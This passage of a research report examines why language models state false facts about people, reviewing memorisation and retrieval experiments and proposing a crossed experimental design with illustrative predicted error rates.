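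The model began giving overconfident answers about unfamiliar people at almost the same time. Zucchet and colleagues tested it on 16,000 people who were not in its training data. The best possible prediction for these people gives each possible detail a probability equal to its overall frequency. For birthdays in the toy world, that is 1/365 for every date, with a loss of 8.5 bits. A model that gives 30% to one arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 9.0 bits. In the experiment, the loss on unseen people rose above the best possible level soon after the plateau ended, so the model was putting too much probability on wrong details.

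Calibration alone doesn't predict this result. It explains why a model names a birthplace for an unfamiliar person, but a calibrated model would guess birthplaces in proportion to their overall frequencies. The model probably also had enough memory, since 64,000 biographies at about 50 bits each amount to 3.2 million bits, and 44 million parameters could hold about 88 million at 2 bits each. The model may have confused unfamiliar names with similar names it knew, which would resemble the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe.

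The model was less confident on average about people missing from its training data than about people in it. This does not necessarily contradict Guo and Li's prediction that some false claims score exactly like facts, because an average could hide a minority of false claims with very high scores, and this model's memory was probably not scarce.

Zucchet and colleagues also fine-tuned their model on information about new people. Its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. The attention patterns barely changed, and a small network without attention behaved similarly, so the researchers attribute the collapse mainly to changes in the feed-forward layers, which store the associations.

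In another run, they trained a model on details about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest. It learned those 8,000 well but got only about half the details right for the other 120,000. Fine-tuning on these rarer people raised this to nearly 70%, without the sudden collapse that new people had caused. Insufficient training therefore explains many of the errors about rare people better than a full memory does, although compression also predicts errors on rare facts.

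### When repetition causes the error

Seeing a fact more often can also lead a model to a wrong answer. In *When the Wrong Key Wins*, Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) ask a model whether Eric Clapton or Rod Stewart was associated with Warner Bros. Records but not with the act All-Stars. The second clue rules out Clapton, but the model chooses him anyway. Tong and colleagues suggest that the model associates the record label more strongly with Clapton, and that this outweighs the second clue.

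To test the effect of frequency, Tong and colleagues invented 50 pairs of people and continued training three models on facts about them. The people in each pair shared some facts, but the training data included a shared fact more often for one person than for the other. As this imbalance increased, the models' preference shifted towards the person who appeared with the fact more often. On the study's measure of preference, which compares the log-probabilities of the two answers, the shift grew from 0.03 to 0.23 in Qwen 2.5 and from 0.01 to 0.56 in Ministral 3.

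Retrieval accounts can explain this result, because a model can store both facts and still retrieve the wrong one. Explanations based on missing data or scarce memory don't predict it. However, the experiment measured which of two given answers the models preferred, not how often they generated false ones. On real questions, individual clues influenced right answers about as much as wrong ones, so a strong association alone doesn't indicate an error.

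### A crossed design

A fuller test would vary frequency, memory and the form of the question together. Zucchet and colleagues have already proposed increasing the number of people while keeping the network the same size. They expect this to make names harder to tell apart, and the model therefore more confident about unfamiliar people. Calderon and colleagues compare facts in their original context with the same facts in new questions. The design below combines these ideas and is original to this report.

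Researchers would train two models from scratch on text about invented people with arbitrary birthdays. In the text, 1,000 people appear 100 times each, another 1,000 appear once, and a further 1,000 never appear. Storing the 2,000 birthdays in the text takes about 17,000 bits. One model can retain that much, and the other only 4,250 bits. Each model has to complete the sentence that gave the birthday and then answer new questions about it. The models can't abstain at this stage.

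The table gives the percentage of wrong dates expected under each account if its cause is the only one at work. The compression figures assume that the smaller memory stores whole birthdays, starting with those of the frequent people, and has room for about 500. The retrieval figures use GPT-5's recall rates from WikiProfile, which are 78% for popular facts and 53% for obscure ones. All the figures are only illustrations, since the real rates could be very different.

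| Appearances in text | Memory | Test | Calibration | Compression | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Ample | Original context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 | Ample | New question | 0 | 0 | 22 |
| 100 | Scarce | Original context | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| 100 | Scarce | New question | 0 | 50 | 22 |
| 1 | Ample | Original context | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Ample | New question | 0 | 0 | 47 |
| 1 | Scarce | Original context | 0 | 99.7 | 0 |
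| 1 | Scarce | New question | 0 | 99.7 | 47 |
| 0 | Either | New question | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |

The entries for calibration are zero, even though the singleton rate is central to that account, because the errors it predicts are about people who never appear in the text. Under all three accounts, the model has to guess about those people, so the last row doesn't favour any of them.

To test the calibration account, researchers could first let the models write freely and count the invented birthdays. The account predicts a minimum rate of invented birthdays that depends on how many people the text leaves out, not on the size of the memory. Researchers could also allow abstention and train copies of each model with different penalties for errors. With a large enough penalty, the model with ample memory should abstain on people who never appear in the text and lose few correct answers. If recall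 is the problem, it should also abstain on birthdays that it can still complete in their original context.

Several causes probably operate at once, and the design would let researchers estimate the size of each. Suppose both models train on the same text. For questions about the frequent people in the original context, the model with ample memory is right 95% of the time and the smaller model 40%. The smaller model's shortage of memory then accounts for 55 points of error. On new questions its accuracy falls to 30%, so it recalls about three-quarters of what it has stored, and failed recall adds another 10 points.

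Existing studies cover some of the cells:

- Allen-Zhu and Li, and Pan and colleagues, varied both frequency and model size, but measured facts in text like the training text. They cover the original-context tests.
- Berglund and colleagues cover reversed questions about facts that a large model had met in 30 paraphrases.
- Zucchet and colleagues cover common, rare and unseen people with memory that was probably ample. Their test sentences had new wording but still gave the name first.
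- Guo and Li cover facts seen many times with scarce memory, but their models judged claims instead of answering questions.
- WikiProfile has counterparts for most of the rows, with page views standing in for frequency and model size for memory.

None of these studies tests new questions about facts that appeared exactly once in a model whose memory is known to be scarce.

### What could spoil the test

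WikiProfile can't replace the experiment because nobody outside the companies knows how often each fact appeared in a leading model's training data. A little-viewed Wikipedia page may have many copies elsewhere on the web. Counting documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, is better but still inexact, because a document can mention both Oasis and the Boardwalk without stating that the band played its first gig there. Using invented facts avoids both the unknown copies and the inexact counts.

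Researchers would also have to measure a model's memory by what it retains rather than by its parameter count, which was a poor guide in Guo and Li's fine-tuning runs. They could estimate retention from the model's loss on the birthdays, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with their biographies.

Comparing a large model with a small one is also difficult because the large one may be better at understanding new questions. Using one model and filling its memory with other facts would avoid this. But Allen-Zhu and Li found that biographies seen once or not at all can slow the learning of useful facts without filling the memory, and Zucchet and colleagues found a longer training plateau when the data included more people. Researchers would therefore have to train until the loss stops falling and check that the model's memory is full.

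"Seen once" can mean that a fact appears once in the text or that the model processes it once during training. If training makes 100 passes, the model processes a birthday that appears once 100 times, just as it would in one pass through a text containing 100 identical copies. Copying the text reduces the singleton rate to zero, but it adds no information about people the text omits, so it should not reduce errors about them as a more complete text would. The experiment should vary the number of passes separately from the number of independent appearances.

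The wording of the repetitions also matters. Zucchet and colleagues cite earlier evidence that a model must see a fact worded in different ways to learn the fact rather than a particular sentence. A hundred paraphrases could therefore improve recall where a hundred copies would not. The original context must also not contain hints that could help a model with partial memory guess the date.

Finally, a base model may need fine-tuning before it answers questions, and this could damage the stored facts being tested. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that researchers could safely teach the question format using other people whose birthdays the model has already learned. They could then repeat the original-context test to check that the stored facts are intact.
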